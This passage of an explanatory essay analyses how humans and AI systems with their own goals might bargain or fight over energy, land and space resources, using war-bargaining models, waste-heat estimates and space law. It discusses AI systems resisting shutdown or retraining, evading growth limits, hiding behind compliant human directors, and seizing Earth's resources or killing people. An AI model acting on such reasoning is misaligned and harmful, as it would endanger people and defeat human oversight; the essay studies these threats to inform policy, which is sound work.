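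A superintelligence might also kill people to stop them from building a second one. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching everyone closely enough to prevent this. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make the risk negligible using much less than a trillionth of its resources. He considers weak AI systems more dangerous in this respect, because they might be unable to secure their position without killing people.

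Someone else might also reward a system for sparing people. Christiano suggests that people who kept control of AI could simulate systems that believed they had won a conflict with humans, and give resources to those that behaved kindly. A system that had really won could not be sure it was outside such a simulation. If sparing Earth meant giving up 2 parts in a billion of its resources, doing so could be worthwhile even if it only slightly raised the system's chance of a reward as large as everything it had. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea back to 2007 and notes that Soares rejects it. The system would also have to decide that such simulations were more likely to reward sparing people than some other behaviour, and nobody knows how it would judge that.

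### Waste heat

An AI system could make Earth uninhabitable without touching any farms or houses. Machines on Earth produce waste heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. Christiano considers climate damage from rapid industrial growth a much more important danger than a Dyson swarm.

Earth reflects about 30 per cent of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the rest, which comes to

0.7 × 1.74 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts.

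One per cent of this is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, a little over 60 times humanity's present energy use. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, Earth's absolute temperature would have to rise by about a quarter of one per cent for it to radiate one per cent more. From an average surface temperature of 288 kelvin, the warming would be

288 × 0.01 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.7 °C.

This simple estimate leaves out climate feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker land and sea that absorb more sunlight. Clouds would also change. By a common estimate, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds a little under 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms Earth by about 3 °C. On the same basis, extra heat equal to 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight, or about 2.4 watts per square metre, would cause nearly 2 °C of warming. The oceans would delay part of this for decades or longer.

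The calculation applies to heat that industry adds to the planet, for instance from nuclear reactors or from power beamed down from orbit. Burning fossil fuels adds carbon dioxide as well as heat. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the surface anyway, though dark panels on pale sand absorb more than the sand would.

If industry on Earth started at humanity's present energy use and doubled it every year, using sources that add heat beyond what the planet absorbs from sunlight, its waste heat would reach one per cent of that absorbed sunlight in about six years. Less than seven years later, the waste heat would equal all the sunlight Earth absorbs. The average surface temperature would then be about 70 °C, even without climate feedbacks. Some machines could survive heat that would kill crops and people, so an AI system indifferent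 to human survival might not stop this growth in time.

Waste heat is also one of the better arguments for separation. Industry on Earth can use only about 3 trillionths of the Sun's output if the heat it adds is to stay within one per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, so further growth has to happen in space. But heat from industry in space could still reach Earth. Soares writes that Earth would freeze if an AI system enclosed the Sun. However, if a swarm of collectors enclosed the Sun at Mercury's distance and radiated its waste heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much power in infrared as it now receives in sunlight. Plants would die for lack of visible light, but the planet would not necessarily freeze.

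A gap in the swarm to let sunlight through would then make Earth far too hot, because the planet would receive both the sunlight and the swarm's infrared. Builders who wanted to spare Earth would also have to direct the swarm's heat away from it, for instance by angling the radiators. They would have to keep doing this, and keep failed collectors from drifting into the gap, for as long as anyone lived on Earth.

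### When Earth matters most

As long as an AI system needs people to run chip factories and power stations, killing them would stop its growth. The danger increases once robots can run Earth's industry without people but industry in space still depends on supplies from Earth. At that stage, human energy supplies and land are a large share of the resources the system can reach, and people may still be able to stop it.

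The benefit of taking people's energy shrinks quickly as an AI system grows. Suppose its industry doubles in size every year and can use extra energy immediately. If it uses as much energy as humanity does now, seizing humanity's supply would double its energy and save it a year of growth. If it already has 0.1 per cent of a Dyson swarm, the same seizure would save it about two thousandths of a second.

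By then people could probably do little to resist, so a system with insatiable goals and no concern for them might still take Earth's energy and rock. A system that cared slightly about people could spare them while giving up almost nothing, if it had no close rivals. Moving mines and power stations into space while people still control them could shorten the dangerous period, but it would also give any system that later escaped control a base that people could not easily reach.

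## When the two sides would bargain and when they would fight

Humans and an AI system with its own goals could want the same energy and metal without ever going to war, because fighting would destroy part of what they both want. Most disputes between countries over land and resources also end without violence. Political scientists explain the exceptions by asking what stops two sides from agreeing on a deal that would leave both better off than a war. Their answers also apply to AI systems, as long as neither side could defeat the other while losing almost nothing.

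### Deals that both sides prefer to war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) provides the standard model. Two sides dispute a resource with a total value of 1, and if they fight, the winner takes all of it. Let p be the AI system's chance of winning, and let cₐ and cₕ be what the AI system and humans each lose by fighting, whoever wins. The AI system's expected gain from fighting is then p − cₐ, and the humans' is 1 − p − cₕ.

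Now consider a deal that gives the AI system a share x. The AI system prefers the deal to war if x is greater than p − cₐ. Humans prefer it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cₕ, which means that x must be less than p + cₕ. Both sides therefore prefer any deal in the range

p − cₐ < x < p + cₕ.

The bargaining range is the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is cₐ + cₕ, the sum of the AI system's and humans' losses from war, so it exists whenever war would cause any losses. For example, if the AI system has a 30 per cent chance of winning and war would cause losses of 0.1 for it and 0.2 for humans, both sides prefer any deal that gives the AI system between 20 and 50 per cent.

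Scarcity can narrow this range, because the model measures the costs of war relative to the value of the prize, but scarcity alone does not close it. A war that destroyed $10 trillion of equipment would cost a tenth of a prize worth $100 trillion, but only a hundredth of one worth $1,000 trillion. As a resource becomes more valuable, the two sides have less room for error when they negotiate, but they can still find a deal that beats fighting. For the same reason, Fearon rejects the common view that wars happen simply because no world government prevents them.

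The model assumes that the sides can divide the resource and that neither likes to gamble. Energy and metal are easy to divide, but some goals are not. An AI system might want to build a single computer that needed 90 per cent of the available energy and have no use for less. In the example above, humans would give up at most 50 per cent, so no division would satisfy both. The sides could agree to draw lots for the whole supply, but the loser would have to accept the result. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) note in *Causes of War*, a survey of economic models of conflict, that the sides may be unable to make such an agreement binding.

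### Overconfidence and surprise attacks

War becomes possible if both sides are too optimistic. Let pₐ be the AI system's estimate of its own chance of winning and pₕ the humans' estimate of theirs. The AI system will demand at least pₐ − cₐ and humans at least pₕ − cₕ. These demands add up to more than the whole prize when

pₐ + pₕ − 1 > cₐ + cₕ.

In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100, and either can start a fight that costs each of them $20. If both know their chances are even, fighting is worth $30 to each, and they can agree on any split that gives each more than $30. If both are certain of winning, each demands at least $80.

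Two sides could avoid this mistake by sharing what they know, but each has reasons to bluff or keep secrets. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but it could not convince Russia just by claiming to be strong, and revealing its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI system that had found a weakness in human defences would face the same problem, because humans would fix the weakness once they knew about it.

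A large advantage from striking first can also prevent peace. If the AI system wins with probability 0.6 when it attacks first but only 0.2 when humans do, each side gains by surprising the other. A deal can remove both temptations only if the combined costs of war are at least 0.4, the difference between those probabilities. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a duel, but would each shoot the other in the back given the chance. Repeated play does not help, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused wars by themselves, because even in 1914 they became a concern only late in the crisis.

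Slantchev (2005), in the university lecture *Causes of War*, adds the costs of peace to the list of causes, because guarding against a rival indefinitely can cost so much that a war looks cheaper. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The model is therefore useful for identifying dangerous situations, but much less useful for predicting whether any one of them will end in war.

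### A rival that keeps growing

Rapid growth creates a commitment problem, in which a deal that suits both sides fails because one side will later gain by breaking it. Growth causes this through a power shift, a change over time in each side's chance of winning. An AI system whose industry is growing fast might accept a modest share today, but it would have no reason to settle for that share once it was stronger.

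Fearon's condition for a preventive war by the declining side, here humans, takes a few steps to derive. The disputed resource now yields 1 every year. Humans value next year's yield at d times this year's, so the whole future stream is worth 1/(1 − d) to them. The AI system's chance of winning is p₁ this year and p₂ in every later year. A war costs humans c, and the winner keeps the resource for good. By fighting now, humans can expect

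(1 − p₁)/(1 − d) − c.

If they wait, the AI system will use its greater strength next year to demand as much as they would give up without a fight. Humans will then be left with what a war would be worth to them at the new odds. The most the AI system can offer in compensation is the whole of this year's yield, so waiting is worth at most

1 + d × [(1 − p₂)/(1 − d) − c].

Humans do better to fight now if the first amount is larger. Multiplying both by 1 − d and simplifying gives

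d × p₂ − p₁ > c(1 − d)².

Treating p as the AI system's share of all resources links this condition to growth. In this example, the AI system starts with 30 units and humans with 70, and human resources double every 30 years. With d at 0.9, the whole future stream is worth ten years of output. With c at 2, humans lose two years of output by fighting a war. The right-hand side of the condition is then 0.02.

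| Doubling time of the AI system's resources | Its share after one year (p₂) | d × p₂ − p₁ | Value to humans of fighting now | Most that waiting could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.31 | −0.02 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| 3 years | 0.35 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| 2 years | 0.37 | 0.03 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 1 year | 0.46 | 0.11 | 5.0 | 4.1 |

Humans would fight if the AI system's resources doubled in less than about two and a half years, but not if they grew more slowly. NASA's 1980 lunar factory design assumed a doubling time of one year.

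At a doubling time of one year, both sides would prefer a permanent 60–40 split to war. The split would be worth 6 to humans and 4 to the AI system, while fighting would be worth 5 to humans and less than 3 to the AI system. But after a year, the AI system could demand about 66 per cent, and humans would do no better by refusing. In this model, humans would start the war even if they never expected the AI system to attack, because they would fear the peace they would have to accept later, as Fearon says of declining sides.

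The model assumes a single shift in power, after which the odds stay the same, whereas real growth would continue. If the same test is applied to each later year and the AI system's resources double every ten years, fighting never becomes the better choice for humans, but the system's share passes half after about 18 years and 80 per cent after about 48. Once it passes 80 per cent, a war would cost humans more than they could expect to win, so the system could demand everything and get it peacefully. Slow growth therefore removes the motive for a preventive war but does not protect what humans own. If human resources doubled as quickly as the AI system's, its share would stay at 30 per cent, and humans would have no motive for a preventive war and would not reach the point where the system could demand everything.

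The result also depends on how the sides negotiate. Fearon lets the rising side make take-it-or-leave-it demands, which gives it all the benefits of avoiding war. Baliga and Sjöström derive a stricter condition, under which war is unavoidable however the two sides negotiate their short-term deals:

(d × p₂ − p₁)/(1 − d) > c + d × cₐ.

If the AI system would also lose 2 from war, the right-hand side is 3.8. If the AI system's resources double every year, the left-hand side is only 1.1, so a procedure that let humans keep more of the benefits of peace might prevent war. They would have to double about every four months to meet the stricter condition.

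A side's share of resources may also be a poor measure of its chance of winning. The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained in *The Paradox of Power* (1991) why the poorer side in a conflict often does better than its wealth would suggest. It gives up little production by fighting and can gain a share of the richer side's larger output. In a simple version of his model, each side divides its resources between production and fighting, and receives a share of total output in proportion to its fighting effort. If one side has 30 units of resources and the other has 70, each devotes 25 to fighting. They produce 50 between them and get 25 each. If one side has 1 unit and the other has 99, the poorer side devotes everything it has to fighting and the richer side devotes 9 units, so the poorer side gets a tenth of the output.

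This could help a small AI system early on, and it could help humans later if they became the poorer side. But the paradox disappears if small differences in effort decide the outcome. If shares depend on the fourth power of fighting effort, the side with 1 unit gets only about 0.9 per cent. Nobody knows which case better describes a conflict between humans and AI systems.

Some historical evidence supports the preventive motive. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, and German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing strength. Fearon thinks the motive usually makes war more likely in combination with other causes, such as secrecy about each side's strength or willingness to fight.

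### Concessions that strengthen a rival

Humans could try to keep the peace by giving an AI system some of the energy and factories it wants, but these would also make it stronger. Finland faced this problem in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns refused partly because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

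Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave, only for them to come back for more. In one of their examples, each side loses 0.1 in a war, and a challenger with a share x of the resource wins with probability 0.5 + 0.4x. A challenger that starts with 10 per cent of the resource will attack unless it gets more. But a larger share also makes it stronger, so it will remain peaceful only if it gets at least 67 per cent. The other side would rather fight than let the challenger have more than 64 per cent, so no single transfer can prevent war.

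Handing over the resource gradually can work if the challenger can at least promise to stay peaceful until the next transfer. With the same odds, a discount factor of 0.9 and war costs of a tenth of the resource's total value, a challenger that starts with 10 per cent holds about 17 per cent after one transfer and 38 per cent after five, and its share approaches 67 per cent. The other side still eventually loses most of the resource, but it keeps more in the meantime and avoids the cost of war.

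This solution can fail if a transfer causes a sudden jump in power. Sending chips to an AI-run lunar industry year by year would be a gradual concession, since humans could stop the shipments if the system broke the agreement. Giving it a complete chip factory could end its dependence on Earth at once. The best time to negotiate may therefore be in the years before a space industry can make everything it needs, though any deal would also have to hold after that point.

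### Why an AI system would be an unfamiliar opponent

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025) applies the bargaining model to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. His three main concerns are information failures, power shifts and a lack of focal points (obvious limits that each side expects the other to respect). The AI side could be a single system, many copies acting together, or a group of different systems that had learned to cooperate, perhaps by organising strikes and then pooling money for their own protection. Goldstein does not assume that AI systems would form a government. The conflict might also begin as a civil war in a country with weak institutions.

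Both sides would find it hard to estimate their chances of winning. A score on a test of AI ability does not translate into a probability of victory, and AI systems' internal workings are hard to interpret. They can behave unpredictably in new situations and make decisions much faster than people, and chemical and biological weapons may not affect them. The fighting might take place largely over computer networks, where there are few past wars to learn from.

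These difficulties would matter less if both sides made the same mistakes, but Goldstein expects them to disagree because humans and AI systems may analyse evidence differently. Many people might also refuse to believe that a machine could be a serious opponent, and so see no reason to bargain with it. Bluffing would work better than usual because neither side would have reliable figures to check the other's claims.

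Goldstein expects power to shift because AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing, and because new abilities sometimes appear suddenly. AI systems may also speed up AI research, which would make later systems improve faster. Some disputes would be about future power. A system would become stronger if humans let it improve itself and more vulnerable if it accepted an off switch, so a compromise on either question would change what each side could demand next.

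However, an AI system that had just become much better at designing weapons would still have to build them to gain military strength, unless it could win through cyberattacks or by taking over existing equipment. The motive for a preventive attack would therefore depend on how quickly a system could turn new abilities into physical power, and on whether humans could use the same advances.

The lack of focal points could make a war more destructive. Countries at war have often limited the fighting by recognising a border or coastline, or by not using nuclear weapons. Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. The table gives the value of each outcome to humans first and to the AI system second.

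| | AI system fights a limited war | AI system fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Humans fight a limited war | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0 / 0.3 |
| Humans fight a total war | 0.3 / 0 | 0.1 / 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both show restraint, but a side does worse by showing restraint if its opponent shows none. With these numbers, limiting the war is worthwhile only for a side that thinks its opponent is more than 50 per cent likely to show restraint. Human armies can build such confidence because each side has cities and civilians that the other could attack in retaliation. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be inside human cities, so humans might be unable to attack them without killing many people.

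His remedies follow from these causes:

| Problem | Goldstein's proposals |
|---|---|
| Information failures | better tests of military ability, research into how AI systems work internally, war games, and AI systems that analyse evidence as people do |
| Power shifts | limits on how fast AI systems improve, and on their use to improve other AI systems |
| Missing focal points | separate civilian and military AI systems, a published list matching each human city with a computing cluster, and a territory for AI systems, perhaps in Antarctica |
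| AI systems uniting against humans | varied designs, and legal and political rights that tie each system to an existing country |
| Too little to gain from peace | trade with AI systems, and democratic institutions that include them |

Some of these proposals could have unwanted effects. A separate territory would give both sides a clear boundary, and the boundary would be clearer on the Moon than in Antarctica, but humans would find a distant territory harder to inspect. Limits on growth would remove the preventive motive, but an AI system with its own goals would have reason to evade them. The hope that democratic AI institutions would bring peace is based on how rarely human democracies fight each other, a pattern that may not hold for a state whose voters can copy themselves.

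The model also treats humans and AI systems as two united sides. In practice, some governments might ally with an AI system against other governments, or one AI system might help humans against another. Goldstein considers his analysis general enough to cover many such arrangements, but alliances could change the odds and the deals available.

He accepts that the model fails if AI systems become vastly stronger than humans. A person who steps on an anthill doesn't need to bargain with the ants, because the ants can do little damage in a fight. With AI systems that strong, p is close to 1 and cₐ is close to 0 in the bargaining model, so humans can expect to keep almost nothing. If AI systems went quickly from easy to control to overwhelmingly powerful, his proposals might have little time to help.

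### Contracts and property for AI systems

Goldstein's suggestion of trade builds on work with the legal scholar Peter Salib. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AI systems should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, all rights that corporations already have. The proposal does not depend on AI systems being conscious and does not include the right to vote.

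The argument starts from present law, which treats an AI system as its owner's property. A company has reason to switch off or retrain a system that only partly shares its goals, because a better-aligned replacement would earn more. A capable system would have reason to resist, and governments would probably help the company. The company would get most of the benefit of shutting the system down, while everyone else would bear most of the risk of retaliation.

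Salib and Goldstein describe this situation with the following payoffs, again listing humans first. Ignoring the other side means pursuing one's own goals without attacking it.

| | AI system attacks | AI system ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Humans ignore the AI system | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the AI system attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If it ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Attacking is therefore better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AI system. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

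Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein assume that an attacker gains from surprise and that each attack aims to disable the other side permanently. They acknowledge that other payoffs are possible, but chose a prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

Threats of punishment would not deter an AI system that already expects humans to delete it, because it has nothing to lose. A right not to be switched off would give it something to lose, but humans could not credibly promise to respect that right as AI systems became more powerful. The right would also benefit the AI system only by making humans worse off, so whether it prevented conflict would depend heavily on the starting payoffs.

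Trade can benefit both sides. People might give an AI system computing time for its own projects in return for a cure for a cancer. Courts could enforce small bargains like this, but they couldn't enforce a promise by either side never to destroy the other, because the destroyed side could not sue. The small bargains would still give both sides a reason to avoid war, which would end all future trade. If an AI system owned property, the law could also use fines to deter it from fraud or violence.

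In the table, peace is worth 3,000 to each side and an attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000, so trade must add more than 2,000 to each side's payoff to make peace worth keeping. Even then, a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. If trade adds 3,000, peace is the better choice only for a side that thinks its opponent is more likely than not to keep it. If trade adds 10,000, a little over an 11 per cent chance that the opponent will keep the peace is enough. More trade would therefore reduce the trust that peace requires, but some trust would still be necessary.

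The main weakness in the argument is that the AI system may not need human trading partners. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, but as the tutoring example showed, the value of people's work can still fall almost to nothing. If an AI system could use the energy and land people hold to produce far more than people could sell to it, the loss of trade would do little to deter it from taking them. Salib and Goldstein accept that an extremely powerful system might need nothing from humans, though they expect human labour to stay valuable for longer than many people think.

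Property rights could also make AI systems more powerful, since a system that could own mines and reinvest its profits might double its resources faster. That would strengthen the motive for a preventive war. Salib and Goldstein recognise the danger that AI systems would use their rights to gain power, but they think the incentive to cooperate would outweigh it. The proposal also conflicts with Korinek's analysis, in which refusing AI systems property rights was one way for humans to keep the income from scarce land and energy. Rights that made war less likely could therefore make it easier for AI systems to outbid households for these resources.

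### What resource conflicts between people suggest

Wars between people offer some evidence about which resources are dangerous to share. *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (2012), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Mikhail Golosov, Aleh Tsyvinski and Pierre Yared, examines a country that could invade another for a resource that is running out. The risk of war depends on how much buyers cut back when the price rises. If they can't cut back much, the value of the resource increases as the supply shrinks, and so does the reward for seizing it.

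If a 1 per cent rise in price reduces purchases by only half a per cent, halving supply quadruples the price and doubles the total value of sales. If it reduces purchases by 2 per cent, halving supply cuts the value of sales by nearly a third. Substitutes make buyers more responsive to prices, so energy from space could reduce the temptation to seize energy on Earth. It would do less to reduce the temptation to seize farmland or a rare ingredient that neither side could replace.

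Acemoglu and his co-authors also found that markets can make war more likely, because each mining firm ignores the effect of its own sales on the risk of invasion. A government can prevent some wars by controlling prices and output, but in other cases these controls cause one.

The location of resources also affects whether countries fight. In *The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars* (2015), Francesco Caselli, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner compared the distances between oilfields and national borders with records of conflicts after the Second World War. Conflict was more likely when one country in a pair had oil, especially near the shared border. When both had oil, conflict was more likely if one country's oil was much closer to the border than the other's. A country can capture an oilfield near the border without conquering the rest of its neighbour.

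*This Mine Is Mine!* (2017), by Nicolas Berman, Mathieu Couttenier, Dominic Rohner and Mathias Thoenig, studied conflict within African countries from 1997 to 2010. It compared the locations of mines for 14 minerals with records of violence, using half-degree grid cells about 55 kilometres across at the equator. The researchers used changes in world prices to separate the effect of mining from other local causes of violence. Higher prices led to more violence near mines, and the rise in mineral prices could explain up to a quarter of the average level of violence in African countries over the period. Armed groups that gained control of a mine also spread the fighting to other areas, which fits the idea that captured resources can pay for further attacks.

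The settlement pattern matters too. Baliga and Sjöström cite research that found that ethnic conflict is most common where groups are partly separated but have no clear boundary. This gives some support to Goldstein's worry about data centres inside cities, although the research was on human groups.

These findings apply most directly to people who use AI as a tool. Sunlight is spread across an enormous area, whereas a small, valuable site near a rival's base, such as an icy crater at the Moon's south pole, is more like an oilfield near a border. States might therefore fight over such a site even if space as a whole had plenty of energy and water.

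The evidence is much weaker for AI systems with their own goals. In all these studies, both sides were people, who needed food, feared death and could usually expect to live beside their opponents again after the war. An AI system might consider the loss of a thousand copies minor. Captured mines and power stations could also strengthen it faster than they could strengthen a human army, which has to recruit and train people. The African data suggest that control of valuable sites can help violence spread, but we can't use them to estimate how much faster it would spread if the captured equipment could build more fighters by itself.

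## Who may claim resources in space

States have agreed that no state may own any part of space and that every state may use it, but they have not yet agreed how much anyone may take. They would have less reason to fight over an icy lunar crater, for example, if they had already agreed who could mine it.

### The Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the foundation of space law. It has 118 member states, according to *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, an opinion paper by two astronomers (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026). Under Article I, every state is free to explore and use space. Under Article II, no state may appropriate any part of it, whether by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation", or in any other way. A government can therefore build a base on an asteroid, but the asteroid does not become its territory, however long the base stays.

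Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private firms. The "appropriate" state must authorise and continually supervise a firm's activities. The treaty does not define "appropriate", so it can be unclear which state must supervise a firm that has its headquarters in one country, launches from a second and controls its machines from a third.

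Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a launched object keeps jurisdiction and control over it in space, and the object's owners still own it. The 1972 Liability Convention requires launching states to pay for damage their objects cause on the ground, regardless of fault. They must pay for damage in space only if they, or people they are responsible for, were at fault.

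The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan call the treaty a weak legal instrument because it has no real means of enforcement and no procedure that definitively settles disputes. They also think it favours whoever arrives first. States must avoid harmful interference with one another's activities, so latecomers would be limited to sites and activities that did not disturb existing operations. They still consider the treaty the best option available.

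### Who owns what a miner digs up

The Outer Space Treaty does not mention mining. The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 entitles American citizens and companies to own, use and sell the resources they extract in space, as long as this is consistent with US international obligations. It also states that the United States claims no sovereignty over any celestial body. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the water. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws.

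The Artemis Accords take the same view of mining. The United States and seven other countries signed these non-binding principles in 2020, and more than fifty countries have now joined. Members also plan to announce "safety zones" around their operations and ask others to coordinate before entering. A zone should end when the operation does, but a long-running mine could keep its zone for a century.

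Russia objected to the 2015 act at the United Nations, and neither Russia nor China has signed the accords. The Moon Agreement of 1979 takes a different approach, under which members agree that nobody can own lunar resources still in the ground, and that they will set up an international system to govern mining when mining is about to become feasible. Fewer than twenty states belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

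A working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is drafting non-binding principles on space resources and plans to finish them in 2027. The committee works by consensus, so one state can hold up the principles.

Whether Article II limits how much a firm may extract is disputed. Few people would call a bag of Moon dust national territory, but mining an entire 100-metre asteroid would leave nothing of it for other states to use. The treaty does not define "celestial bodies", so it is unclear whether it covers an asteroid that small.

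### A mine run by AI

Suppose an American firm puts an AI system in charge of an asteroid mine. The firm owns the metal it extracts under a 2015 American law, and the United States is responsible for the mine under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. Because the AI system is a tool, its decisions count as the firm's. If the system sends a boulder into another country's probe, the United States is liable only if it or the firm was at fault. No treaty settles whether relying on the system counts as fault when it makes a mistake nobody could have foreseen.

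It is also unclear what continual supervision means for a mine so far away that orders take many minutes to arrive. Barentine and Venkatesan argue that the US government is already giving up some of its supervisory role to satisfy private space companies.

The law is also unclear about self-replicating industry. Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty gives states jurisdiction over objects launched into space, but a robot built at a mine from asteroid metal was never launched. The mining firm would probably own the robot, because the article's ownership rule also covers objects constructed on a celestial body. It is less clear which state must register it or has jurisdiction over it. After ten doublings, machines from Earth would make up less than a thousandth of the industry, so this uncertainty would apply to almost all of it.

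### Solar collectors without a territorial claim

A firm that puts solar collectors around the Sun could say that it claims no territory. The state that authorises the firm would be responsible for its activities and would have jurisdiction over each collector that the state launched and registered. One collector is plainly lawful under Article I of the Outer Space Treaty. A swarm that caught 90 per cent of the Sun's light would effectively exclude other users, but no rule sets the share at which use becomes appropriation.

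Other states could ask for consultations if they expected harmful interference. If the consultations failed, no court would have automatic jurisdiction to order the firm to stop. The 2015 act would not settle the matter either, since it names water and minerals as examples of space resources but does not mention sunlight.

The law is clearer about open claims of ownership than about occupation without a claim. In 1976, eight equatorial countries declared that they owned the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. A satellite in this orbit stays over one spot on the ground. Other states did not accept the declaration. It would be harder to challenge a firm that filled an orbit with useful equipment without claiming to own it.

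### An AI system that nobody controls

In the example of the lunar plant that stops following commands, the state that registered the plant would keep legal jurisdiction over it, and the launching states would remain liable for damage under the 1972 convention. People harmed could therefore seek compensation through their governments, but that would not give anyone control of the plant.

The owner's government might argue that the plant's work was no longer a national activity, because the system was acting against its owner's orders. Other governments could reply that that government had failed to supervise the plant. The rules do not clearly settle this dispute, and they are even less clear about machines that the system builds for itself, which might not be under any state's jurisdiction.

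These rules could also delay a response. A foreign government that disabled the plant without permission from the state that registered it might violate that state's rights, unless the government could justify the attack as self-defence. The system has no duties under the treaty, because it is neither a state nor a legal person. If states gave AI systems property rights, as Salib and Goldstein propose, claimants could at least sue the system.

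An AI system might also avoid this problem by working through a company whose human directors approved everything the AI proposed. Legally, this would look the same as the asteroid mine, with an owner and a responsible state.

### How SpaceX's application became a licence

Low Earth orbit already shows how using a resource can exclude others even when the user doesn't own it. On 30 January 2026, SpaceX applied to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that Amazon's satellite company Kuiper Systems, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to refuse. Objectors warned of collisions, satellites that fail to leave orbit, and debris that injures people.

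Amazon told the FCC that launching SpaceX's proposed one million satellites would take more than 220 years, which implies about 4,500 a year. According to Crisolago's *Amazon tried to kill Musk's plan for 1 million AI satellites*, the company argued that every other operator would have to plan around a constellation "that may never exist". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026) reports that astronomers expect reflected light to spoil images and the computers' waste heat to interfere with infrared telescopes.

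When the FCC approved the constellation on 25 November, it rejected the petitions and ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction, according to Marcia Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). It was satisfied with SpaceX's promise to coordinate with the US National Science Foundation. The astronomers complain that the licence does not formally require this coordination and that no other licensing agency can consider their concerns.

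The FCC's approval covers only backup radio links, including those for emergency commands and data about a satellite's condition, according to TechRadar. SpaceX must coordinate with federal agencies before it uses one of the two frequency bands, and the FCC must still accept a further debris plan for satellites above 600 kilometres. The licence lasts 15 years. Because the FCC's authority comes from its control of radio, a constellation that communicated only by laser might not need such a licence, though its rockets would still need permission to launch.

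### How first use becomes a lasting claim

The licence does not make SpaceX the owner of any orbit. SpaceX told the FCC that it wanted no exclusive rights to orbits or spectrum, and that it would accept interference from the main users of its backup frequencies. Blue Origin asked the FCC to add a condition stating that the licence gave no right to particular orbital shells, the layers in which satellites fly. SpaceX called this a truism and objected that the condition would apply only to its licence.

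A company can still gain much of the benefit of ownership by occupying an orbit first. Later operators have to choose orbits and frequencies that work around its satellites. If each satellite lasts five years, the company will have filled its orbits about three times by the end of a 15-year licence. A regulator that refused to renew the licence would then have to shut down a working system with paying customers.

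The deadlines help SpaceX keep its place because it needs only one working satellite in the first seven years, by November 2033. It must then have 100,000 working by November 2035, 500,000 by November 2038 and the full million by November 2040. It could lose the authorisation if it misses a deadline. Meeting the last one could mean launching half a million satellites in two years.

SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive its usual processing round, in which the agency considers competing applications for the same frequencies together. The company argued that the waiver would bring its computing services to users sooner. Under international rules, operators that file later generally have to coordinate with those that filed earlier, so filing early benefits even a company that is years from launching.

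Amazon has also tried to protect its planned orbits. It once asked the FCC to keep SpaceX's second-generation Starlink satellites at or below 580 kilometres, the lowest altitude in Amazon's own plans. SpaceX described such requests as demands for a monopoly.

Regulators can take back some of these advantages. In June 2026, the FCC waived a deadline for Amazon to deploy 1,616 satellites but removed the company's spectrum priority until March 2028, as Stan reported in *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment* (2026). Amazon depends on American licences, so it has a strong reason to accept the penalty.

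Deadlines stop companies from reserving orbits they never use, but they also reward whoever builds fastest. A similar rule for the whole solar system would give most of the resources to the party whose industry doubled fastest. No single agency could apply such a rule to everyone. Marcia Smith cites a list of nine companies planning orbital data centres, of which only five are American and need the FCC's approval.

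### Dividing resources before anyone can reach them

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, counts races for resources beyond Earth among the main challenges of advanced AI and recommends starting work now on the rules for property claims. MacAskill's later Forethought essay, *How to Make the Future Better*, suggests delaying large-scale extraction and settlement. It offers several possible rules and warns that some of its ideas could be harmful.

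The table compares these delays with three other approaches.

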